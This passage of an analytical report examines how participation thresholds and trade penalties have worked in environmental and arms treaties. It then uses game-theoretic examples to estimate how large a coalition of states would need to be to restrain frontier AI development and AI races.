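The students in these experiments had very little to lose if a treaty failed, but governments have much more to lose. Over the past few decades, governments have tried most of the devices in the models, from participation thresholds to trade bans. Their treaties show how those devices perform when countries differ in size, can wait for years and bargain over other matters at the same time. But nobody assigns clauses to real treaties at random, so it is hard to tell what any one clause achieved.

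### How high negotiators set thresholds

Most environmental treaties don't take effect on signature. Ronald Mitchell and colleagues recorded what brings each of 517 agreements into force, according to *Other codings of IEA design features*, Université Laval's guide to treaty data. Signing is enough for 88 of them, but 424, or 82 percent, take effect only after countries meet some condition. The condition need not be a number of ratifications, so the share with a participation threshold may be lower.

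Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* compares the thresholds of 50 treaties. The median threshold is 5 countries for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 20 for the other 21. Yet the group with the higher median took effect sooner, after a median of 1.9 years compared with 3.6 for the intellectual property treaties. One explanation is that negotiators require 20 ratifications when they already expect 20 governments to ratify promptly.

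*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys statistical studies of ratification, including Leinaweaver's study of 55 environmental agreements, which found that agreements with participation thresholds and precise targets attracted more ratifications. Supposedly, these clauses made the commitment more credible. But negotiators may have written such clauses into treaties they already expected to be popular, which could also explain the finding.

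Some thresholds require particular countries to ratify. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required ratification by specific states or groups of states. Diallo suggests that these treaties are meant to spread norms, which they can do sooner if they take effect easily. A government that protects its own citizens' rights also loses little if another government does not, so it has less need for a guarantee that others will join. A 2009 report by Rebecca Johnson for the UN's disarmament research institute, cited by Diallo, found that officials debating ratification often look at the threshold to judge whether a treaty is worth joining.

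### Who can block a treaty

The choice between counting countries, weighting them and naming them matters a good deal in practice.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, including industrialized countries with 55 percent of that group's emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
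| Kyoto's second period | 144 countries | December 2012 | December 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 countries with 55 percent of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 countries | June 2023 | January 2026 |

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 percent and Russia for 17 percent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialized countries could reach only about 47 percent without Russia, which gave Russia a veto.

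Russia benefited from this position. At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin announced that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. The case closely fits the theory of hold-out power, although the EU had other reasons to want Russia in the WTO, so not all of these concessions were made to secure ratification.

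The concessions achieved little beyond bringing the protocol into force. Russia, which decided whether it took effect, had promised only to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. Those emissions had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so the treaty didn't require Russia to do anything.

Kyoto's second set of targets covered 2013 to 2020 and needed acceptance by 144 countries, three quarters of the protocol's members. Brumme and Rübbelke report that ratifications reached that number only on 2 October 2020, so the targets became binding on 31 December, a few hours before they expired. They see this as a failure of global coordination. The case also illustrates the doubt about whether ratifiers would do nothing if too few countries joined, because the EU had been carrying out its own second-period target since 2013 without waiting for the threshold. A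 government that put off ratifying therefore had no reason to fear that European cuts would stop.

The Paris Agreement has a similar double rule, but countries met it in less than eleven months. Its 55 percent threshold is a share of world emissions, which spread the power to block among more countries. China and the United States together produced about 38 percent by the official count, so the other countries could have brought the agreement into force without either. The agreement also requires less of its members. Each country must have a target but chooses its own, so a government could ratify without accepting anything it had not already planned. The quick entry into force is therefore weak evidence that the threshold was well designed.

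The nuclear test ban treaty is the opposite case. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 outside it. The other eight are the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Diallo uses the treaty as an example of a threshold set too high.

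In the ten-country example, a threshold of ten works because a country that refuses to join loses 15. Countries that refused the test ban have lost much less. From 1999 to 2024, only North Korea carried out nuclear test explosions, so the other holdouts got most of the treaty's intended benefits while keeping the option to test. The case also shows why requiring unanimity among named states suits security treaties poorly, even when negotiators have a good reason for it. A ban without the states most able to test would have been worth little, but those states also had the most to give up by joining.

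The High Seas Treaty, on marine life in waters beyond national control, was to take effect after any 60 countries had ratified it, so no single country could demand much in return for ratifying. The sixtieth ratified in September 2025, a little over two years after governments adopted the text, and the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. By then about 80 countries had ratified. Since membership kept growing past 60, the threshold looks more like an assurance that others would join than a defence against free-riding, or perhaps it was a formality. The treaty mostly sets up procedures, such as those for creating protected areas, and its members will decide later what to protect. The burdens of membership may only become clear then.

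### Penalties in the ozone, shipping and tuna treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that made outsiders want to join. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and bans members from buying them from non-members. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the aim was to bring in as many countries as possible by denying outsiders a competitive advantage and discouraging producers from moving to non-member countries. The protocol could take effect only once 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had joined, so the ban covered most of the market from the start. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 151 countries that joined after the protocol took effect in 1989.

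Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to test whether early members drew in later ones. In the model, the benefit of membership grows over time, and each government decides in every period whether to join or wait. If one country's ratification makes others less keen to join, as in a chicken game, ratifications should be more spread out than the countries' own circumstances would explain. If it makes others keener, as in a coordination game, ratifications should come sooner.

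Bellelli and colleagues report that other countries' ratifications shortened the average time to ratify the Montreal Protocol by 12 percent, or 208 days. Wagner considered trade, fairness, and the risk to a country's reputation and its other dealings as possible reasons. Trade had the strongest effect, shortening the time by about 11 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that a real treaty turned joining into a coordination game. But the effect was only on when countries joined, and it was about seven months out of almost five years. Since nearly all of them eventually joined, we can't tell from the dates how many would have stayed out for good without the trade ban.

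Countries also had other reasons to join. In 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay for developing countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The OECD lists this financing mechanism among the protocol's main innovations, along with regular tightening of the controls. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, which made membership cheaper. The protocol may have caused some of that progress. Dugoua (2021) investigates this by comparing how often patents and scientific articles mention CFC substitutes with how often they mention similar industrial molecules unrelated to ozone. If the treaty did speed up the search for substitutes, it made joining cheaper as well as making staying out more expensive, and membership records alone can't show how much each effect mattered.

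*Using Trade Provisions* notes that a 2003 study by Beron and colleagues disputed that the ban made the protocol more attractive. Bellelli and colleagues describe the same study as finding only weak incentives to free-ride on the protocol. If so, the ban would have had less free-riding to deter.

Trade deals have since reinforced the protocol. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman find that countries ratify its amendments faster when they sign trade agreements, and faster still when those agreements include a commitment to the protocol. The countries that accept such a commitment, however, may be those already willing to ratify. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this sort of link between trade and a public good.

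The shipping agreement MARPOL penalizes ships that don't meet its standards by limiting their access to ports. Members must hold visiting ships to these standards even if the ships fly the flag of a non-member. A shipowner can easily register a ship in a country outside the treaty, but the ship still needs ports where it can unload. MARPOL's participation threshold, 15 countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage, suited this approach. Its members now account for nearly all tonnage, and they have tightened the rules, for example by requiring double hulls on new oil tankers.

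Port rules have an advantage over tariffs because a member can enforce them without giving up trade with a whole country. Any ship that meets the standard may enter, and the shipowner rather than the foreign government decides whether to comply.

The Atlantic tuna convention worked similarly on a smaller scale. Its members restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. According to *Using Trade Provisions*, the owners of these ships pressed their governments to join so they could sell in members' markets. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone changed their fishing practices and became members. These are mostly small countries facing much larger markets, and under the theory a penalty should be strongest in that situation.

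### Penalties in larger samples

Three well-known successes could mislead, because researchers are less likely to write about a trade ban that led no countries to join. *Using Trade Provisions* therefore examines 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It counts the clauses in each that restrict trade and the countries that joined after the agreement took effect.

By its estimates, an agreement of average length and age with no trade clauses attracts about 6.6 later members. Each clause that restricts trade is associated with about 15 percent more later members, so one such clause would raise the number from 6.6 to 7.5. Clauses that encourage trade make no detectable difference.

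The association weakens after accounting for the size of the original members. Adding their total population cuts the estimate based on an index of trade restrictions by almost half and leaves it only weakly significant. Large founders may attract members regardless of the treaty's clauses, which fits the simulations in which a club's market mattered more than its number of members. The index is also a rough measure of penalties on outsiders, because it counts all trade restrictions, including quarantine rules and labels that apply among members.

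Eric Neumayer studied six treaties and 175 countries. Bellelli and colleagues report that the amount a country traded was related to ratification only for the Montreal Protocol and the treaties on endangered species and hazardous chemicals, all of which restrict trade. It was unrelated to ratification of Kyoto, the biodiversity convention and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. If countries that trade more were simply more likely to join any treaty, the relationship should have appeared in all six. The comparison is imperfect because the Cartagena Protocol also makes some trade harder by requiring the importing country's consent.

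### The EU's carbon border charge

Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity into the European Union have had to pay for the emissions from making them. The charge follows the EU's own carbon price, and any carbon price already paid in the exporting country reduces it. A foreign government that taxes these emissions itself therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Resources (2026), the magazine of Resources for the Future, reports that EU officials say the best outcome would be for the charge to raise no money.

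The simulations gave little reason to expect much from a charge of this kind, but officials are more hopeful. The European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* credits the charge with encouraging other countries to develop their own carbon pricing systems. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of world emissions subject to a carbon price rose from 24 to 28 percent. Brazil, India and Turkey have passed laws to introduce a carbon price, and *Resources* cites work by its institute that connects the recent surge of interest in carbon pricing to the EU's charge.

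The timing and some details of other countries' carbon pricing are consistent with a response to the EU's carbon border charge. Turkey sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, so it has an obvious reason to collect the money itself. China is extending its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, three of the products the EU charges for. But China had announced plans to cover heavy industry by 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the charge. To separate the charge's effect from such plans, a study would have to compare countries that sell many of these goods to the EU with similar countries that sell few, before and after 2021.

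The share of emissions under a carbon price is also a poor measure of how much companies pay. The Salata Institute's *Putting climate coalitions into practice* (2026) compares steelmakers' costs in 2025. The headline price was about $85 a ton in the EU and $10 in China. Because steelmakers received free emission permits, their average cost was roughly $35 in the EU and close to zero in China. A government can thus adopt carbon pricing, and raise the share of world emissions covered, without yet charging its industry much.

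The clearest reaction so far may be that other countries are considering similar charges. The Salata Institute counts 11, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Thailand and Turkey. If several large importers adopted matching charges, an exporter would have fewer places to sell without paying, whereas differing charges would mainly mean more paperwork for exporters.

### A coalition without penalties

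By contrast, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets has no penalty. Seventeen countries, including China, and the EU endorsed the idea at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Together they account for about 40 percent of world emissions. Their 400-word declaration covers emissions measurement, accounting rules and help for members in developing their systems, but does not mention trade.

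ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026) describes the coalition's launch in Florence on 7 May 2026. The three founders signed, Germany and New Zealand became the first new members, and several others were expected to follow. Brazil chairs the coalition for two years. The members were due to adopt a work plan at a conference in Wuhan on 15 September.

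Membership is open to countries that already have a national carbon market or carbon tax. This rule makes sense for a forum on running such systems, but it means that even rapid growth in membership will not show that the coalition persuaded any country to price carbon. Such a coalition could still make it easier to agree on a stricter arrangement later, since countries must be able to compare one another's carbon costs before they can link them to trade.

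The Salata Institute's report estimates the effect of a stricter arrangement, in which the coalition's 18 signatories coordinate carbon prices in steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer and charge non-members at the border. Emissions would fall by 557 to 584 million tons a year, about 15 times as much as under current policies. This is only about 1.5 percent of world carbon dioxide emissions, but it would come from four industries. The calculation assumes that all 18 would stay once membership had costs, which the theory gives reason to doubt.

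### Threats against countries that join

Outsiders can also threaten countries before they join a treaty, instead of retaliating afterwards. The dispute over shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, is a recent example.

In April 2025, the agency's members voted 63 to 16 to approve a framework that would make large ships pay for emissions above set limits. Members still had to formally adopt it as an amendment to MARPOL at a meeting that October. Shortly before the meeting, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions on crews, sanctions on officials and a possible ban on their ships from American ports. Members then voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

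The motion would have failed if four countries had voted against the delay instead of for it. We cannot tell how many votes the threats changed, because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed the framework from the start. But Greece and Cyprus, which have big shipping industries, abstained while other EU countries voted against the delay.

Port access, which had helped to spread MARPOL's standards, now made them harder to tighten. The models can easily include this kind of pressure. In the ten-country club with retaliation, a country that leaves the complete club loses 1.5. If a powerful eleventh country could credibly threaten to reduce the payoff of every country that stayed in by 2, each member would do better to leave. The advantage of membership over leaving therefore has to be larger than the loss that opponents can impose on members.

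The EU backed the Cartagena Protocol's rules on genetically modified organisms, while the United States saw them as a threat to its farm exports. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Schneider and Urpelainen in which countries tended to side with whichever of the two they depended on more, economically or diplomatically. A treaty's membership can therefore depend as much on who backs or opposes it as on the problem it addresses.

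### Why the record is weak evidence

Countries choose the clauses of their treaties. Suppose negotiators set a participation threshold of 60 when they know that 80 governments are keen to join, and a threshold of 20 when they know of only 25. The treaties with high thresholds will end up with more members even if the thresholds have no effect. This is a selection problem, because the level of support that led negotiators to choose each threshold also affects how many countries join.

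The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether trade bans help treaties succeed. Negotiators are more likely to include a ban when the harmful product crosses borders, a few countries dominate the market and those countries agree. All three conditions would help a treaty succeed even without a ban. Members seldom impose penalties, but this doesn't show whether the threat of penalties works, because they would be rare if the threat deterred every violation and also if members were unwilling to carry it out.

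Influence between countries is also easy to overstate. In a study of more than 200 agreements, Bellelli and colleagues estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 percent if all its neighbours ratify. Neighbours may well persuade one another, but they also share rivers, fisheries and trading partners, and may ratify at about the same time because the same event worried them all. Researchers try to allow for this by using earlier ratifications to predict later ones, but a shared cause can last for years and affect both.

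The most serious gap in the record is evidence of what countries would have done without the treaty. Real treaties often have far more members than the basic model predicts, but this refutes the model only if they require more than their members would have done anyway. Bellelli and colleagues note that treaties are hard to compare on this point, so it is often unclear whether a popular treaty meets that condition. Of two studies that tried to measure this for European air pollution treaties, one found that members cut emissions further than they otherwise would have, and the other did not.

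The available data suggest that stricter treaties have fewer members. In a study of 200 agreements, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi found that more demanding obligations reduced participation, while monitoring and enforcement clauses did not. Enforcement clauses may fail to deter countries because no country expects to face enforcement, so the second result may not mean that negotiators could add effective enforcement without losing members. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, describe most environmental agreements as lacking effective enforcement or monitoring.

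Counts of enforcement provisions in treaties are uncertain. In the datasets that Université Laval lists, one team found such provisions in 65 of 211 treaties (31 percent). Another team, which used a different sample and counted only specific mechanisms such as compliance committees or boarding inspections, found them in 13 percent of 266 treaties.

Finally, the databases include only treaties that governments managed to conclude. If countries expect too few others to join, they may never finish a text, and the databases don't record the attempt. They therefore leave out many of the problems on which the incentive to free-ride was strongest, which makes participation look easier than it is.

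## What the models imply for the size of a coalition restricting AI

A treaty restricting AI would require states to give up something valuable to avoid a shared danger. The number of states it needs depends on how the danger and the gain from development change with the number of developers outside the treaty. The three cases below use invented numbers for illustration. In each, ten states can build frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time. Each state either develops them or holds back, and payoffs are set to zero in a world with no developers.

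### When the harm adds up

Suppose each state that develops AI adds the same amount of harm, as each ton of carbon dioxide roughly does. A steady rise in AI-assisted fraud might be a harm of this kind. Developing AI gives a state a benefit of 5 and imposes a harm of 2 on every state, including itself.

This is the earlier all-or-nothing example, except that cooperating means holding back instead of acting. Whatever the others do, a state gains 3 by developing. The stable coalition has three members and the other seven states keep developing, so the treaty prevents less than a third of the harm. If AI causes this kind of harm, an AI treaty would need the same remedies as a climate treaty.

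### When any one developer can cause a catastrophe

Now suppose that each developer has a probability *p* = 0.1 of causing a catastrophe that costs every state 100, and that these risks are independent. Developing is worth 6. If *m* other states develop, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9^*m*. A state's restraint makes a difference only in that event, since otherwise the catastrophe happens anyway. Holding back therefore pays if

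100 × 0.1 × 0.9^*m* ≥ 6.

| Other states developing | Expected loss avoided by holding back | Gain from developing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6 | Hold back |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6 | Hold back |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6 | Hold back |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6 | Develop |
| 9 | 3.9 | 6 | Develop |

A state does better by holding back if at most four others develop. Full restraint is stable, because a state that broke it would gain 6 and expect to lose 10. But this is a coordination game, and it is also stable for all ten to develop, even though the chance of catastrophe is then 65 percent and each state's payoff is −59.

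Some people building AI describe their position in similar terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too (cited in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

A participation threshold of five would be enough here. Once five states are bound to hold back, each of the other five faces at most four other developers, so it also gains by holding back. Without a threshold, the coalition could stop growing at two states. Two states acting together would each give up 6 to avoid an expected loss of 8.2, even with the other eight developing. A third state would give up 6 to avoid an expected loss of only 4.8, so it would stay out.

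The threshold of five depends on the risks being independent. If the danger lies in the technology itself, the first developer might create the whole 10 percent risk and later ones add nothing. Full restraint would still be stable, but once one state developed the technology, the others would have no reason to hold back, so the treaty would need all ten states to join. Real risks probably fall between these extremes, since developers use similar methods but take different precautions.

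### When developers split a prize

In the third case, the risks are independent again, but developers share a prize of 20 equally instead of gaining 6 each. The prize could be a market or a military advantage.

| Other states developing | Share of the prize | Expected loss from developing too | Net gain from developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 8.1 | −1.4 |
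| 3 | 5 | 7.3 | −2.3 |

Exactly two states develop in equilibrium, as in a game of chicken. Each of the two gets 10 − 19 = −9, and the other eight get −19. Even the two developers would be better off if both stopped, but one that stopped alone would get −10.

Persuading one state to stop developing AI achieves nothing if another can take its place. If ten states are able to develop it, a treaty without penalties doesn't reduce the number of developers until nine of them have joined.

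If every state that develops faces a penalty, one slightly above 1 is enough to deter the second developer. The remaining developer then has the whole prize to itself, so stopping it takes a penalty above 10. If the nine members split this equally, each has to impose a little over 1.1. A penalty of 5 would leave one developer and a 10 percent risk. That developer may well be a large economy that trade penalties hurt relatively little, as the United States was in Bourany's climate simulations.

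### When governments disagree about the danger

So far, all ten governments have believed that *p* is 0.1. The next table shows how a government's choice changes with its belief about *p* when the gain is again 6.

| Believed chance that any one developer causes a catastrophe | Most other developers at which holding back pays |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | Never pays |
| 10 percent | 4 |
| 20 percent | 5 |
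| 50 percent | 3 |
| 90 percent | 1 |

A government that thinks each developer has less than a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe develops AI whatever the others do. Very high estimates can also weaken restraint. A government that puts the chance at 90 percent sees little point in holding back once two others are developing AI, because a catastrophe is already very likely.

Suppose some of the ten governments (the sceptics) put the probability at 5 percent and the rest put it at 10 percent. With up to four sceptics, only the sceptics develop. If a fifth government becomes sceptical, all ten develop, so one government's change of mind can end the treaty.

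A small side payment could prevent this. If everyone else holds back, a sceptic expects to gain only 1 by developing, while each of the other nine expects to lose 10 as a result. A payment slightly above 1 would keep the sceptic in the coalition, but it would also give other governments a reason to pretend to be sceptical.

If developers split a prize, more states develop AI when governments are sceptical. If all ten governments believed that the chance was 5 percent, four states would develop it instead of two.

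### Why N is small, and why it may grow

In these examples, N counts only the states able to build frontier AI systems, not the almost two hundred countries that could sign a treaty. A country that can't build these systems gives up nothing by promising not to, and its promise removes no risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses two players because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also treats the United States and China as the two primary actors. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assumes that no agreement would be viable without both.

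Countries without frontier developers still matter if they can penalize developers or control something developers need, such as advanced chips. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Ansink and co-authors in which a country can be a member, a free-rider or a supporter. Supporters back the treaty without joining the coordinated effort, and countries without frontier developers could play a similar role.

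The next table shows the effect of a larger N when any developer can cause a catastrophe, with *p* = 0.1 and a gain of 6. The last column assumes that a government considers every other able state equally likely to develop.

| Able states | Others that must hold back before a state gains by doing so | Holding back pays if each other state's chance of developing is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | 100 percent |
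| 6 | 1 | 97 percent |
| 10 | 5 | 55 percent |
| 20 | 15 | 27 percent |
| 50 | 45 | 10 percent |

With five or fewer able states, no state can face more than four other developers, so each holds back even without a treaty. With more than five, the coalition can tolerate only four developers outside it. That limit stays the same as N grows, so the coalition must include a larger share of the able states, and governments need more confidence in one another.

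Falling development costs raise N by letting more states build frontier systems. They also increase each state's gain from developing. If that gain rose from 6 to 8, a state would benefit from holding back only if at most two others were developing, and if it exceeded 10, a state would never benefit from holding back. A treaty that works among a few states today could therefore fail later even if the danger stayed the same. Negotiators would have to keep bringing in states as they became able to build frontier systems, or keep development expensive.

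*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of competing firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the thinking that people do. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed, which makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

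### Races between two countries

Most formal models of AI races have only two players, so they can show when both would hold back but not how many countries would join a treaty.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of AGI development. The model assumes that one of the two will develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either or both adds danger, which lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

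Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it is less than *c*. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
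| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

With the lower value of *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With the higher value, each prefers the baseline pace if its rival keeps to it, but once one country accelerates, both incur *c* anyway, so the other accelerates too. This is the situation described earlier, in which the first developer creates all the danger.

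The baseline pace still leads to AGI, so the model concerns a slowdown rather than a ban. In the model, both countries also assess the risks and rewards in the same way. Abraham and colleagues write that extensions such as differing perceptions or additional players could change the result.

Roussel and colleagues model a choice between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both states. The key quantity is the cost of that catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

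- below about 1.6, both race;
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does;
- above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is well ahead may pause while the one behind races.

Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. These are weak evidence about the multiple in their model, because a government can set up a safety institute and still want to win the race. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities).

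A country that expects to win the race has less reason to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values for the prize and the risk. If the leading state wouldn't gain, the lagging state could offer it concessions.

### When a rival will deploy anyway

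*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) assumes a race is already under way and reaches a bleaker result. The leader pays to deploy AGI and takes the prize if the system is safe, but leader and follower suffer equally if it is unsafe. The expected damage is therefore the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the country's choice between them.

Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and does 100 in damage to each country if it is unsafe. With a prize of 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Each country would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes with this property the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and doubling the damage would raise the upper limit to 62.5.

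Tan's result is consistent with RAND's. In RAND's model, a country that expects its rival to hold back compares accelerating with nobody accelerating, so the danger affects its decision. The country in Tan's model compares deploying AI itself with its rival deploying it. A treaty would therefore have to change what governments expect of one another, which is easier before a race than near its end.

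The complete cancellation also requires that a second developer add no risk. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players. In the earlier case with independent risks, however, the incentive to hold back shrinks with each additional developer but never reaches zero.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of it would delay deployment until the two countries together expected to gain from it. Another remedy is to make the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To deter the leader fully, the collateral would have to be twice the damage to each country, which Tan accepts is impossible when the damage is global ruin.

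Other researchers are less sure that a country should race whenever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not settle whether a country should race even when its rival is certain to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. On that view, rational states would probably not need an enforcement mechanism, but they would still need a way to know what their rivals were doing, because each would hold back only if it expected the others to.

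### Paying a laggard with technology

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which one country keeps developing AI and the other stops. Both countries can accumulate knowledge through research, and one starts ahead. The first to reach an unknown threshold of knowledge gets a transformative AI that benefits it and harms the other. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both.

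Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing. The leader can reach transformative AI without being overtaken, the laggard gets useful technology for free, and both face fewer accidents.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal can depend on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. If losing did less harm to whichever side lost, they would not agree at any gap, because the leader would have less to fear and would always prefer to race.

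Paying the laggard in cash would sometimes fail where sharing technology would work. The leader would pull further ahead until it no longer needed to pay, and a laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it fell too far behind. Sharing technology keeps the laggard's threat to resume racing credible. Stafford and Trager also find that some deals survive even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, or when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries.

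Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons, and that some studies link help with civilian nuclear energy to a greater likelihood of seeking them.

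The deal doesn't stop development. In the prize example, it would reduce the number of developers from two to one, and only if no third state could take the laggard's place. If ten states were able to develop AI, the leader might have to buy off the other nine.

### Does a race that can end rule out a pause?

Some sceptics argue that pausing is always the losing choice. Rivals normally cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, so its rivals could not punish it afterwards. Since no government can be sure that its rivals are not racing in secret, the sceptics conclude that each should race.

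The catastrophe example tests the sceptics' argument directly, because states choose only once and nobody can punish anyone afterwards. Full restraint is still stable. A state that breaks it gains 6 and expects to lose 10, so no threat is needed to deter it. The sceptics' argument must also assume that winning is worth more than the risk a state creates for itself by trying. If the gain were above 10, they would be right about this example. Their dispute with supporters of a pause is therefore largely about the size of the gain from winning and the size of the danger.

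Secrecy also matters, but a government can gain from holding back without being certain that others will do the same. Suppose ten states are able to develop the restricted AI and each one that does adds an independent risk. A state is then better off holding back as long as each of the others is no more than 55 percent likely to develop it. If the first developer creates all the risk, that limit falls to 5.5 percent, so suspicion alone could end the treaty.

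Future punishment can also work in a game that will end, provided nobody knows when. In a second version of RAND's model, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries accelerate for good if either one does so. If their returns in the meantime are the same at either pace, the condition for keeping to the baseline reduces to

*c* > (chance that AGI arrives in the next round) × (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

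With a *c* of 10 and an advantage of 16, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, cooperation holds as long as the chance of AGI in the next round is below 62.5 percent. This is because a country that accelerates gets its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but faces the added danger whenever AGI arrives. This reasoning fails when countries can see that AGI is imminent. If they know the date in advance, cooperation can unravel from the last round back to the first.

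*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that ends in disaster rather than victory. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

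In one version of the model, the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria. Above 1, keeping pace remains an equilibrium but racing does not. If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much lower disaster rate would be enough to restrain the firms.

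The model has no final prize that lets a winner escape its rival, so its results don't address the objection of sceptics who expect one. They do support the sceptics' concern about secrecy, because a cheater that can hide new systems for a time can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if systems stay hidden for a short enough time, but at high levels they can do so however long systems stay hidden.

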